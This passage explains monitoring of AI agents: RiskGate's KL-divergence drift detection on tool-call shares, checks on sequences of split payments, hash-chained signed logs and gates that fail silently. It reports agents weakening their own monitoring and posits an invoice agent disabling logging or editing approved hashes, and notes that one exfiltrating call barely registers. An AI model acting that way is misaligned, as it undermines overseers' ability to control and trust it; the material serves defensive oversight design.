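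### Watching for changes in behaviour

An agent can pass every permission check and still start to behave differently. Drift detection looks for such changes by comparing an agent's recent actions with its earlier ones. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) proposes RiskGate, a system that does this partly by tracking how often an agent calls each tool.

RiskGate uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of proportions differs from another. If *q* is a tool's share of the agent's calls at approval and *p* is its share now, the divergence is the sum of *p* × ln(*p*/*q*) over all the tools. It is zero when the shares have not changed. The figures below are invented for an invoice agent that had a web tool from the start.

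| Tool | At approval | Ordinary week | Unusual week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail reader | 60% | 58% | 50% |
| Payments database | 38% | 39% | 30% |
| Web tool | 2% | 3% | 20% |
| Divergence from approval | 0 | 0.003 | 0.30 |

The unusual week scores about 100 times as high as the ordinary one, so an alarm with a threshold between the two scores would go off. The alarm would not show the cause, which could be an attack, a new model or a batch of suppliers who had all moved offices. A component inventory could help because a reviewer could check whether any listed component changed that week.

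Drift detection is poor at catching a single harmful act, such as theft through one malicious email. If the agent makes 1,000 calls a week and one extra web call sends out the payment records, the divergence is only about 0.00002. The method is better suited to gradual changes.

RiskGate also checks for harmful sequences of permitted actions. Marín and Chaudhary give the example of five transfers of $4,800 to the same destination, each normal by itself. If the invoice agent could release payments under 500 euros without the clerk, ten payments of 490 euros to one account would pass a check on each payment but fail a check on the weekly total. A company could write a rule limiting the weekly total without any statistics.

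There is no evidence yet that RiskGate makes agents safer, because Marín and Chaudhary leave quantitative tests to later work. They cite Rath's simulation of 847 workflows, in which task success fell by 42% and the decline typically began after 73 interactions. That suggests drift could be a serious problem, but a simulation is weak evidence of how often real agents drift or how much a detector would help.

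Marín and Chaudhary say they would rather accept false alarms than miss a danger, but the published scoring penalises a false positive twice as heavily as a false negative. The system uses this scoring to adjust its alarm threshold, so the heavier penalty would normally lead to fewer alarms.

### Records that an agent can change

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's monitoring of them. This is a problem for every method that relies on logs, because a record that the agent can alter is weak evidence of what it did, even if it has no intention of hiding anything. For example, the invoice agent might respond to a request to speed up its work by switching off the logging of tool calls, because logging is slow.

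The same applies to the gate. If the agent can edit the folder that holds the approved hashes, it could update a hash to get a blocked tool working again. The hashes, logs and alarm settings should therefore be on a system that the agent has no permission to change. That restriction needs careful checking, because the agents in the July 2026 incident communicated through a service that nobody had intended for that purpose.

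Oswal and Cadeddu make their log harder to alter by including a hash of earlier entries in each entry and signing it with a key the agent does not have. If someone changes an old entry, the hashes after it no longer match. Customers can export a copy and check it with a separate program. Somebody who controlled both the database and the signing system could still rewrite the whole log, but anyone with an older copy could tell.

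A gate can also stop working without any interference. Oswal and Cadeddu report that one of their own programs for verifying records verified nothing for 50 days while reporting that it was ready. It treated the absence of errors as a sign of health, so it did not detect that it was checking nothing. Bharti's scanner had a similar fault. About 4% of its safety verdicts applied to descriptions that the registry no longer published, and in half of those cases the description was already out of date when the scanner assessed it.

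A company can test the gate for such failures. Once a week, it could have the invoice agent's server offer a harmless tool that nobody has approved. If the tool reaches the model, the gate is broken. If the gate withholds the tool but no reviewer responds, nobody is reading the approval requests.
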